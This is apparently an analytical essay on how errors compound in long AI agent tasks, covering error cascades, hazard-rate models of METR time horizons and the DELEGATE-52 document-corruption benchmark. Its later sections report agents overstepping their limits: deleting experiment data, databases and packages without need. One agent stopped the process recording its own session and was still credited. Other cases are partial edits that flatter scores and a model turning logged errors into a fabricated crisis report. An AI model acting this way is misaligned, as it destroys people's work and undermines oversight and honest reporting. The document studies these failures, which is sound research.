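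In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the late steps contained many faults in checking the work or declaring it finished. Their categories don't separate checks that repeated an earlier assumption from checks that were careless. In the running-sum experiment, self-verification failed because the models made slips while checking the total, even though they knew how to check it. A more accurate model might avoid those slips, but it would still approve the migration if it took its expected dates from the same false belief.

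### Fresh and inherited mistakes

According to the judge model's labels, fresh mistakes made up 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third, so later mistakes were more often consequences of earlier ones. The number of fresh mistakes may not have fallen, however. An agent would show the same percentages if it made 58 fresh mistakes in each of those thirds while its inherited mistakes rose from 42 to 91. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, since two judge models agreed on them only moderately well (a kappa of 0.64).

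Rahman and colleagues also calculated how often one wrong step follows another, using the step labels that human annotators had checked:

| Kind of work | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Terminal work | 5.3% | 58.1% |

In the table, an error is more than ten times as likely after another error, but the true causal effect is probably smaller. Some runs involve harder tasks or weaker models, and these would contain clusters of errors even if no error caused another. An agent that issues the same bad command ten times also adds nine pairs of consecutive errors to the data. The running-sum experiment rules out these explanations, though only for a very simple task. Together, the two studies make it likely that errors do cause further errors in real work.

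### Limits on how far errors spread

The results for thinking models suggest that self-conditioning is avoidable. They are weaker evidence about inherited errors, because a model can have high turn accuracy without repairing a total that is already wrong. The agents in LongDS-Bench wrote out their reasoning before acting, but cascade errors were still common. An agent that reasons carefully about request 24 won't find a mistake in the scores from request 12 unless it goes back and checks them.

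Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, a paper for a 2027 conference, examined how far an inherited error can spread. At each step they compared the state of the task implied by the agent's actions with the true state. In one experiment they used puzzles with different dependency depths, which means roughly how long a chain of earlier results each step relies on. They compared pairs of runs and measured how far apart their errors grew:

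| Dependency depth | Average divergence | Steps until divergence levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 1.88 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 1.91 | 10.3 |

Divergence was about sixteen times as large at depth 2 as at depth 1, but increased very little at greater depths. In every case, it levelled off within about 12 steps, which suggests that a small error does not keep growing for as long as a run continues.

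A limit on divergence is only mildly reassuring, however. A puzzle contains a limited number of facts, so errors may stop spreading because few facts are left to get wrong. The migration error also stops spreading once the agent has converted every call. Longer tasks still allowed more total damage. Song and Cai added up the error over each unbroken stretch of wrong steps, and the largest sum rose from 7 to 490 as they lengthened the puzzles.

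They also found that agents can continue to act sensibly after losing track of the task. They scored the validity of the agent's current action and the accuracy of its implied state, each from 0 to 1, and subtracted the second score from the first. At intermediate conclusions in GAIA tasks, the difference was 0.857. The actions there were nearly always valid even though the implied state was mostly wrong, so someone checking each action separately would have found few problems.

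Wrong beliefs were much less persistent in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Song and Cai estimate that agents left a wrong state with probability 0.97, but they also left a successful state with probability 0.82, so their correct beliefs were hardly more stable. Agents in a household also get frequent corrections. An agent that wrongly believes a mug is in the cupboard finds out when it opens the door, whereas the migration agent can query its new table repeatedly without seeing anything that contradicts its dates.

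## Whether success falls exponentially with task length

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right can still fail most tasks that take 100 steps. If p is the chance of getting each step right and the task has n steps, then:

- chance of success = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, the chance is about 37%. Solving the equation for n gives the length of task that the agent completes with a chosen probability s, where ln is the natural logarithm:

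- reachable length = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The calculation assumes that every step has the same error rate, that an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another, that the agent never repairs an error, and that any single error ruins the task.

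Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this argument in talks in 2023 about tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time. He concluded that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the answer's length. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, similarly suggested that agents fail at long tasks because they must succeed at every one of a long series of subtasks. This fits an observation by METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

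Sinha and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

### Errors that the agent repairs

Agents do repair some of their errors. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, and r the share of errors that the agent fully repairs:

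- chance of success = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If the per-step error rate e is 1% and the agent repairs 90% of its errors, it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time instead of 37%. At 1,000 steps, its chance of success falls to 37%. Repairing a constant fraction r of errors lets the agent complete tasks 1/(1 − r) times as long, here ten times, with the same chance of success, but that chance still falls exponentially with task length. Harmless errors have the same effect as repaired ones.

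We can therefore learn little from an exponential curve about whether agents repair their errors. An agent that makes one error in 100 steps and repairs 90% of them has the same curve as an agent that makes one error in 1,000 steps and repairs none. Ord, however, took the roughly exponential decline in METR's data as a sign that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues measured recovery rates of 72% in software runs and 19% in terminal runs, which give a rough idea of how much repair could matter. Using these rates for r, with the same 1% error rate and 100 steps, gives success rates of 76% and 44%. However, the recovery rates describe whole runs, which can contain several errors, and they include mistakes that never needed repair.

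A constant r is probably unrealistic too. Lock-in often happens within one step after the decisive mistake, so an agent may have a good chance of repairing an error immediately but very little chance twenty steps later.

### Errors that come in clusters

Errors are not independent either. The earlier comparison of consecutive steps showed that a wrong step is far more likely after another wrong step. A two-state Markov chain is a simple way to work out what this implies. In this model each step is either correct or wrong, and the chance that the next step is wrong depends only on the current one. If a is the chance of going wrong after a correct step and b the chance of returning to a correct step after a wrong one, then:

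- long-run share of wrong steps = a / (a + b)
- average length of a series of wrong steps = 1 / b

The table applies this to the rates from Rahman and colleagues, for an agent that starts in the correct state:

| | Software repair | Terminal work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step (a) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Correct after a wrong step (b) | 59.6% | 41.9% |
| Long-run share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |
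| Average series of wrong steps | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Chance of 50 steps with no error | 22% | 7% |
| The same chance if equally many errors were independent | 9% | 0.3% |

When errors cluster, the same number of errors falls in fewer runs, so more runs are flawless. A pⁿ calculation based on the average error rate therefore underestimates the chance of a flawless run. High error rates after a wrong step don't imply that long tasks succeed less often than pⁿ predicts.

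Even so, agents rarely complete 50 steps without an error in either kind of work. If every error were fatal, they would fail at least 78% of 50-step software tasks. The high recovery rate in software runs shows that most errors there are not fatal. In terminal work, agents rarely recover, so the assumption that every error is fatal is much closer to the truth.

These rates pool many models and tasks, so they don't describe any particular agent. The chain also leaves out anything that happened before the current step. An agent's chance of error may rise with the number of past errors in its context, as in the running-sum experiment, and a two-state chain can't represent that.

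### Why a correct step is not a repair

In the chain, an agent that takes a wrong step in terminal work has a 93% chance (1 − 0.581⁵) of taking at least one correct step in the next five. Yet only 19% of terminal runs with a mistake succeeded.

The two figures differ so much because a "correct" label covers only the step itself, not the earlier work that step relies on. In the invented migration of customer records, an annotator could reasonably label the step that groups the calls by month as correct, even though the calls have the wrong dates.

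The labelling rules also never count passive reading as wrong, so an agent that issues a bad command and then reads a file is labelled as back in the correct state, even though it has repaired nothing. Rahman and colleagues therefore measure recovery by whether the agent finally solves the task.

A more realistic model would track whether the work so far is sound or corrupted separately from whether the latest step is correct. For most of the migration, the agent takes correct steps on corrupted work. The outcome depends on the chance that the agent repairs the corrupted work, which the 41.9% in the table does not estimate. The reruns by Shen and colleagues come closer, because they start from the actual files and measure how often the agent goes on to succeed.

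### Constant or falling hazard

Much of the debate about exponential decline uses human working time to measure task length, because step counts are hard to compare between tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. The hazard rate is the agent's chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given success so far.

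Ord reanalysed METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. He proposed that each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate per minute of human working time. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

- S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon works like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it.

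METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of 15 minutes, so the 80% length was 25% of the 50% length. Ord considered this ratio close enough to the exponential model's prediction, given the noise. Later models were further from the prediction. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 18%, and the figures for OpenAI's o3 give 22%.

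A ratio below 32% suggests that success falls off more quickly on short tasks, and more slowly on long ones, than a constant hazard predicts. Hamilton (2026), in a blog post, tested this by fitting a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for a changing hazard:

- S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s sets the time scale. When κ = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard falls as t grows if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

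These differences matter a great deal away from the 50% horizon. The table shows what each κ implies for an agent or person whose 50% horizon is two hours:

| κ | Success on 12-minute tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 6% | 39 minutes | 104 seconds |
| 0.6 | 84% | 20% | 18 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 31% | 6 minutes | 0.08 seconds |

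The last figure is absurd, since skilled people can reliably do many things that take longer than a tenth of a second. The curve was fitted to tasks lasting minutes and hours, so it is unreliable at that extreme.

Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord to revise his view. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate, mainly because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He still regarded high-reliability horizons as very uncertain. The Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as the log-logistic curve METR uses, but predicts a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long.

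### What a falling curve can hide

METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. A falling hazard could therefore reflect differences between the tasks. Hamilton describes it roughly as agents becoming more reliable as they work through a task, perhaps because they correct themselves, but the curve can't establish that.

Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and its hazard is constant on each kind, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard tasks. Its average success rate is then 71% on one-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the 71% with a single constant hazard would predict only 6% at eight hours. The average hazard appears to fall because nearly all of the agent's successes on long tasks are on easy ones, even though its hazard within each task stays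 constant.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Differences between tasks are certainly large. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new measurements, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

OpenAI's internal figures show a similar pattern. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, a constant hazard would predict 21% for the longer group (0.46²). The difference may come entirely from the kinds of work in each group. Agents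 succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training but only 25% of the time when writing code to run models. Staff also chose which tasks to delegate.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026), which is separate from the Terminal-Bench study by Zhao and colleagues, shows that a horizon curve reveals little about how the hazard changes during a task. Any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazards rise. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, and the usual fit gave κ = 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton found for the best AI models. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because they predict exactly the same curve.

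### What repeated runs can show

Running the agent more than once on each task provides the missing information, under certain assumptions. In Zhao's model, a task has a difficulty Z, and the agent's chance of completing it in one run is:

- p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

The parameter k describes how the hazard changes within a task, while Hamilton's κ describes the average curve across tasks. If two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is p², which doubles the exponent. Making the task 2^(1/k) times as long also doubles the exponent, so two successes at length t are as likely as one success at length 2^(1/k) × t. This holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over all tasks.

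For an agent with a two-hour horizon in single runs, the length at which two runs both succeed half the time would show which way the hazard goes:

| Length at which both runs succeed half the time | k | Hazard within a task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.5 | Falls |
| 60 minutes | 1 | Constant |
| 85 minutes | 2 | Rises |

Zhao applied this method to METR's two public releases of results from individual runs, which contain 170 and 228 tasks. No model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range for a falling hazard. In the earlier release, the intervals for all five of the strongest models lay entirely in the range for a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the same data, which Zhao cites, had a broadly similar result. On average, the single-run horizon was about 2.3 times as long as the horizon for four successes out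 of four, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times as long.

The evidence for a rising hazard is fairly fragile. In the later release, only three of the five models that Zhao could test with separately launched runs showed it. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with actual human attempts, none of ten models did. The method also assumes that difficulty per unit of time has the same distribution in short and long tasks. If runs of the same task share some other influence, such as a faulty server, they will tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the hazard appear to rise. Errors in the human times can have the opposite effect.

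Even a reliable estimate of k would shed light on what happens during a run only if a two-hour task resembles the first two hours of a longer one. Otherwise, a high k might only mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time. Zhao recommends testing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. The running-sum experiment did something similar for one simple task, and the chance of a new error rose as the model went on. For ordinary agent work, we don't yet know whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant within a task. The falling hazard in Hamilton's fits is weak evidence that agents recover from their mistakes.

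### METR's time horizons

METR fits a curve to each agent's success rate by task length, and the agent's horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. METR measures length by how long the task takes people, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works unattended for eight hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR wants long tasks in which later work depends on earlier work, such as repeatedly debugging a complex system, rather than lists of separate problems, so its horizons are relevant to compounding errors.

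METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Marcus objected to the excitement about this result in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, because a 50% success rate is little evidence of reliable performance.

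In November, METR extended its tasks to include much longer and more open-ended work, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

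The trend in horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

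The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks became hardly any harder for AI as their length rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but steadily harder beyond that. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The finding also counts against any simple exponential decline in success with human minutes, because success would then have to keep falling between 2 and 30 minutes.

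METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Without those measurements, choosing between the Weibull and log-logistic curves at high reliability is mostly guesswork.

Mistakes may also have more serious consequences in real work than in the benchmark. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work, one of which is that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the 80%-success horizon for research work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Both points suggest that a benchmark horizon overstates the length of work an agent can do when a single mistake has serious consequences, though the OpenAI figures also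 depend on what staff chose to delegate.

### Longer horizons and hidden mistakes

Horizons can grow quickly even if agents get no better at handling hidden errors. Under the repair formula, the horizon depends on the rate of unrepaired errors, and an agent can lower that rate by fixing more of the errors it sees.

Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps. Of these errors, 90% produce a visible signal, such as a failed command, and the agent repairs some of them. The other 10% are hidden, and the agent never repairs them. Any unrepaired error ruins the task.

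| Visible errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per step | 50% horizon | Unrepaired errors that are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55% | 126 steps | 18% |
| 90% | 0.19% | 364 steps | 53% |
| 99% | 0.109% | 636 steps | 92% |

The horizon becomes five times as long, although the agent makes hidden errors as often as before. If it repaired every visible error, the horizon would reach 693 steps, and it could grow further only if hidden errors were prevented or found. The agent could prevent some by reasoning more carefully, or a harness could have several copies of the model vote on each step.

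A hidden mistake also wastes more work as horizons grow. With a constant hazard, the first fatal error in a failed run at the 50% horizon comes, on average, 44% of the way through. If the agent doesn't notice and works to the end, the remaining 56% of the run builds on the error, which is about 70 steps in the first row of the table and 354 in the last. The agent in the last row succeeds on far longer tasks, but each of its failures wastes about five times as much work and is much more likely to have begun with an error that nobody saw.

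Some hidden mistakes never count as failures in the horizon data. METR scores its tasks automatically and reports that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole. The migration would have passed an automatic test that checked only the number of records and the format of the dates.

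## Corrupted documents, migrations and lost data

A test that counts records and checks date formats doesn't check whether the contents are still right. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) compares the contents themselves. Its benchmark from Microsoft Research, DELEGATE-52, measures how much of a document survives when a language model edits it 20 times and nobody checks the results.

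### Edits that should cancel out

The benchmark covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, crystal structures and weaving patterns. The researchers collected 310 real documents, about six of each kind, most of them 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. For each document they wrote 5 to 10 pairs of instructions, one to change the document and one to reverse the change. For example, the model has to split the ledger of a non-profit called Hack Club into separate files by expense category, then merge them back into one file in date order. A model that does both correctly ends up with the original ledger, so nobody has to write out the right answer to each edit.

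A run consists of ten pairs, or 20 edits. The model starts every edit in a fresh session that contains the current files and one new instruction, so it has no memory of what the document used to say. By default the session also contains 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edit doesn't need. The researchers calculate a score after each pair:

- score after k edits = similarity between the original document and the document after k/2 pairs

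A separate program for each kind of document extracts the contents and compares them. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but writing 800 g lowers it a lot. The researchers calibrated the programs by deleting parts of documents and requiring the score to fall at least in proportion to the amount deleted.

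Writing 52 such programs is laborious, but simpler methods miss much of the damage. Laban and colleagues also had GPT 5.4 rate how well edited documents matched the originals. When the two versions were similar in length, its ratings correlated with the content scores at only 0.47. Judge models tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked like the originals. This comparison treats the content scores as correct, although the programs must make some errors too.

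### Scores after 20 edits

On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 lost 25% of the content, and the full set of 19 models lost 50%. The table's last column projects each model's score, assuming every pair of edits does as much proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Projected after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
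| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |

Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 had almost the same score after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. Laban and colleagues conclude from cases like this that a short test does not predict performance over a long series of edits. This is true of the amount of damage, but much less true of how the models rank. Across all 19 models, ranked by their published averages, the order after two edits has a correlation of about 0.97 with the order after 20. A short test would therefore be a reasonable way to choose between most of these models, but a poor way to decide whether any of them can safely edit a ledger unsupervised.

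All five models in the table lost less than the projection. One reason is that most documents have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so the model has to repeat some, and repeated edits do less harm. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 kept 87% of the content when it repeated the same pair ten times and 67% when the pairs varied. Laban and colleagues suspect that ten different pairs for every document would have produced larger losses. GPT 5.4's score kept falling after 20 edits, though more slowly, and reached 59% after 100.

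Python code was an exception. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a kind of document if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits, and 17 of the 19 models met this standard for Python. Most models fell short for every other kind of document, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for only 11 of the 52. The researchers link the difference to training, since developers can automatically check whether a program works and reward the model accordingly. Many studies of agents use programming tasks, so their results may overstate how well agents handle ledgers, schedules and recipes.

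Longer documents were corrupted more. GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 91% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of 10,000. The gap had been only seven points after two edits. This experiment covered only five kinds of document. Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

### Editing with tools

In the main experiment, the model had to write out the edited files in full, which gave it many chances to alter something by accident. An agent with tools should avoid this, because it can run a short program that changes only the relevant lines. Laban and colleagues built a simple harness that let the model read, write and delete files and run Python code. It listed the irrelevant files by name only, so the model could leave them unopened.

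All four models the researchers tested did worse with the tools, by an average of 6 percentage points after 20 edits. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT 4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%. The researchers think this is probably because using tools made the models read two to five times as many tokens, and because the edits require understanding the text, which a short program can't do. GPT 5.4 made about half of its edits by writing out files directly, even though it could have used code.

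This is weak evidence about agents in general. The harness required a model to change a file before finishing, but not to compare the new version with the old one. The penalty also doesn't seem to grow with the length of the work, at least for GPT 5.4, which was 5 points behind after two edits and 3 points behind after 20.

### Rare but severe losses

Scores in individual runs tend to fall in large drops, even though the average scores fall smoothly. Laban and colleagues counted a loss as severe when a single pair of edits lowered the score by at least 10 points. Severe losses accounted for 81% to 86% of the total damage by the three strongest models, and an even larger share for most of the others.

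Many runs had no severe loss at all:

| Model | Runs with a severe loss within 20 edits | Points lost to severe losses, averaged over all runs | The same points, averaged over affected runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 19 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 27 | 54 |
| GPT 5.4 | 55% | 26 | 48 |

The last column divides the published averages by the share of affected runs. It implies that documents with a severe loss typically lost about half of their content while many others stayed nearly intact, so few lost close to the average of 25%. Someone who tests a model on three or four documents could easily see no damage and conclude that the model is reliable.

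A single error can cause a severe loss. An agent that applies one wrong exchange rate to a whole ledger will get every amount wrong, just as one false belief about time zones moved thousands of calls in the invented migration. The 10-point threshold measures how much damage a pair of edits did, so it doesn't distinguish one mistake with wide effects from dozens of small ones in the same session.

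Laban and colleagues say that stronger models delay severe losses until later in the run, but the figures for GPT 5.4 don't fit this very well. About 14% of its runs had a severe loss in the first pair of edits. Among runs with no severe loss before the final pair, only about 4% had one in that pair. As with the time horizons, this drop in risk may only reflect a mixture of easy and hard cases, and by the end the model is also repeating edits it has already managed.

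### Missing content and wrong content

A missing page is easier to notice than a wrong number. For 38 kinds of document, Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting items such as ledger entries or ingredients:

- coverage = items in the edited document / items in the original (at most 1)
- loss from deletion = 1 − coverage
- loss from corruption = coverage − score

If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 entries and a score of 0.7, deletion accounts for 10 points of the loss and corruption for 20. Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage done by the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage done by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better models do less damage overall, but a larger share of it is corruption, which a reader is likely to miss. Counting records would catch most of GPT 4o's damage but much less of the Claude models'.

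Damage may be discovered when the model can't carry out a later edit because an earlier session deleted the section it refers to. About 8% of the lowest-scoring edits had become impossible for this reason. Usually, however, the next session builds on the damaged document.

### What the test measures

After the paper drew attention, its researchers published a clarification on behalf of Microsoft. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool, not a measure of overall capability, task success or the results users get. The note puts the loss at roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, which corresponds to the paper's five best models, and below 1% for Python. It also says that the simple harness is not representative of commercial systems, which can reduce the damage with verification, specialised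 tools and human oversight. Such a reduction seems plausible, but Microsoft gives no measurements of how much those systems lose.

The clarification is fair, since people rarely reverse every change they request and often glance at the result. But the paired design can also miss errors. If a model converts a ledger into euros at the wrong rate and then converts it back at the same rate, the ledger matches the original, but anyone who used the euro version would have had wrong figures. The tests in the invented migration passed for a similar reason.

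A model could also score well by doing less than it was told to. Laban and colleagues used GPT 5.4 to check about 12,400 edits and found that models attempted at least part of the instruction in 94% of them. But in one in six edits the model did only part of the job, which presumably made the edit easier to reverse. On balance, the scores probably overstate the models' editing ability, but they can't be used as a rate of damage for an office that checks its documents.

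The newest model in the test dates from March 2026. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so later models may well lose less. The score doesn't measure whether their remaining errors are easier to see.

### Destructive actions in successful runs

An agent can also damage something outside its task. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent was building a software project and got the message "No space left on device". To make room, it deleted the largest directory it could find. The build then worked, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. But the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost.

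The agent's mistake was deleting a directory without checking what it contained. No other copy existed, so the mistake was irreversible as soon as it was made. The log shows no sign of the loss, which would become visible only when someone looked for the experiment, possibly months later. The agent had seen an error message, but it was about the full disk, and the deletion cleared it. The run comes from a benchmark, so any real loss was probably confined to a test environment, but the same command on a researcher's own computer would have destroyed real work.

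To find more actions like this, Rahman and colleagues audited all their runs, including the successful ones. The judge model Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 65 unsafe actions. It considered every one of them unnecessary for the task and 75% of them irreversible. In 97%, the agent had not acknowledged any risk. The most common types were:

| Type of action | Number |
|---|---|
| Overwriting files | 19 |
| Deleting data | 17 |
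| Destroying databases | 13 |
| Taking control of system functions | 6 |
| Stopping running processes | 6 |

Many of these actions came late in long runs, when the agent was short of disk space or other resources. One agent deleted the software packages installed in its environment. Another stopped the process that was recording its own session and still received credit for solving the task.

Human annotators had marked 54% of the flagged steps as correct. This is partly because the labelling rules treat a step as wrong only if it leads away from a solution, and deleting somebody's experiment can bring the agent closer to a working build. But hardly anyone who gave an agent this task would accept the deletion. A list of mistakes compiled under such rules will leave out much of the harm an agent does to its surroundings.

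Irreversible destruction was rare among solved runs. Two judge models found between 3 and 14 cases in about 1,150 solved runs, a total implied by the published figures, for a rate of 0.3% to 1.2%. The fourfold difference between the judges suggests that the count of 65 is approximate too. Rahman and colleagues say they used a keyword search to select candidates for the judge, but also that a search by text patterns would have missed 77% of the flagged actions. The two searches may have used different terms. If they did not, some of the flagged actions must have come from a source other than the keyword search.

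Even a 0.3% rate could matter a great deal to a company that runs thousands of tasks a day on machines holding real data. But benchmarks are a poor guide to how often this would happen, because a disposable test environment contains little of value to destroy, and an agent may behave differently on a machine full of other people's files.

### Silent failures in a working assistant

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant that had been running continuously since March 2026 and whose errors can surface days or weeks after they occur. The assistant answers messages over WhatsApp and Discord and runs about 40 scheduled jobs that collect information and send the user summaries. Wu, who built and owns the system, documented all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June in which something had failed while every automatic indicator still showed it working.

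| What went wrong | Incidents | How long it stayed unseen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer behaved differently from what the code expected | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Hours to weeks | A monitoring script crashed on unusual text and stayed off for 7 days |
| The code relied on a false assumption about its inputs or location | 4 | Days | A program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
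| A component hid an error or removed its cause | 5 | Hours to days | An evening summary failed for 2 days with an error message that didn't give the reason |
| A language model turned an error into plausible text | 4 | Hours to days | The assistant reported a crisis that had not happened |
| Someone omitted an operating step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 | Hours to 60 days | Backups to an external drive failed |

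Most of these were ordinary software faults in the code around the language model. The invented crisis was different because the model made the fault harder to see. A malformed character in some collected text cut a request short, and the server returned an error message. A logging function wrote that message to the same channel as the results, so the program saved a series of error messages as news. A language model, asked to find themes in the saved material, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant delivered it to the user as a routine summary.

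The original mistake was in the logging function and was made long before the run. The saved error messages were both the corrupted state and the first visible sign of the mistake. Anybody who opened the file would have seen them, but nobody had a reason to. Until the summary arrived, deleting the file and rerunning the job would have been enough. After that, the user might already have believed the summary or acted on it. Wu's main repair was a single code change that sent log messages to a separate channel.

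In another incident, the agent itself caused the failure. After handling an alert, it saved a note that the task was complete in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as an ordinary notes file, but the surrounding software reserved that name for a control file. Any text in the file triggered an instruction for the model to reply with a fixed code if nothing needed attention. Another component removed that code from outgoing messages, so for 13 hours every message from the user got an empty reply.

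Writing the note caused the problem, even though every component worked as its designers intended. The agent's action may not count as a mistake if nothing available to the agent showed that the name was special. The first visible sign was the first missing reply, which only the user could notice. Emptying the file would presumably have restored the replies at any time.

The longest case, the failed backups, is harder to interpret. Wu lists it as 60 days of silence, but elsewhere calls the same period a 60-day investigation. Six explanations turned out to be wrong before the computer's security log showed that scheduled programs lacked permission to use the drive. The diagnostic tools lacked permission too, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Part of the 60 days was therefore spent looking for the cause of a known problem. During that time, the drive held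 no recent copy from which anyone could restore deleted data.

Other durations are equally rough. In one incident, 67 automatic checks that contained no working code passed every time for months, although Wu lists their category as lasting hours to days. A job that invented its weekly reviews also went unnoticed for weeks. Wu concludes that how long a fault stays hidden depends on how far it is from anything that observes it, not on how complex the code is. The individual cases support this, but 22 incidents with approximate durations can't establish it, and Wu did not measure complexity.

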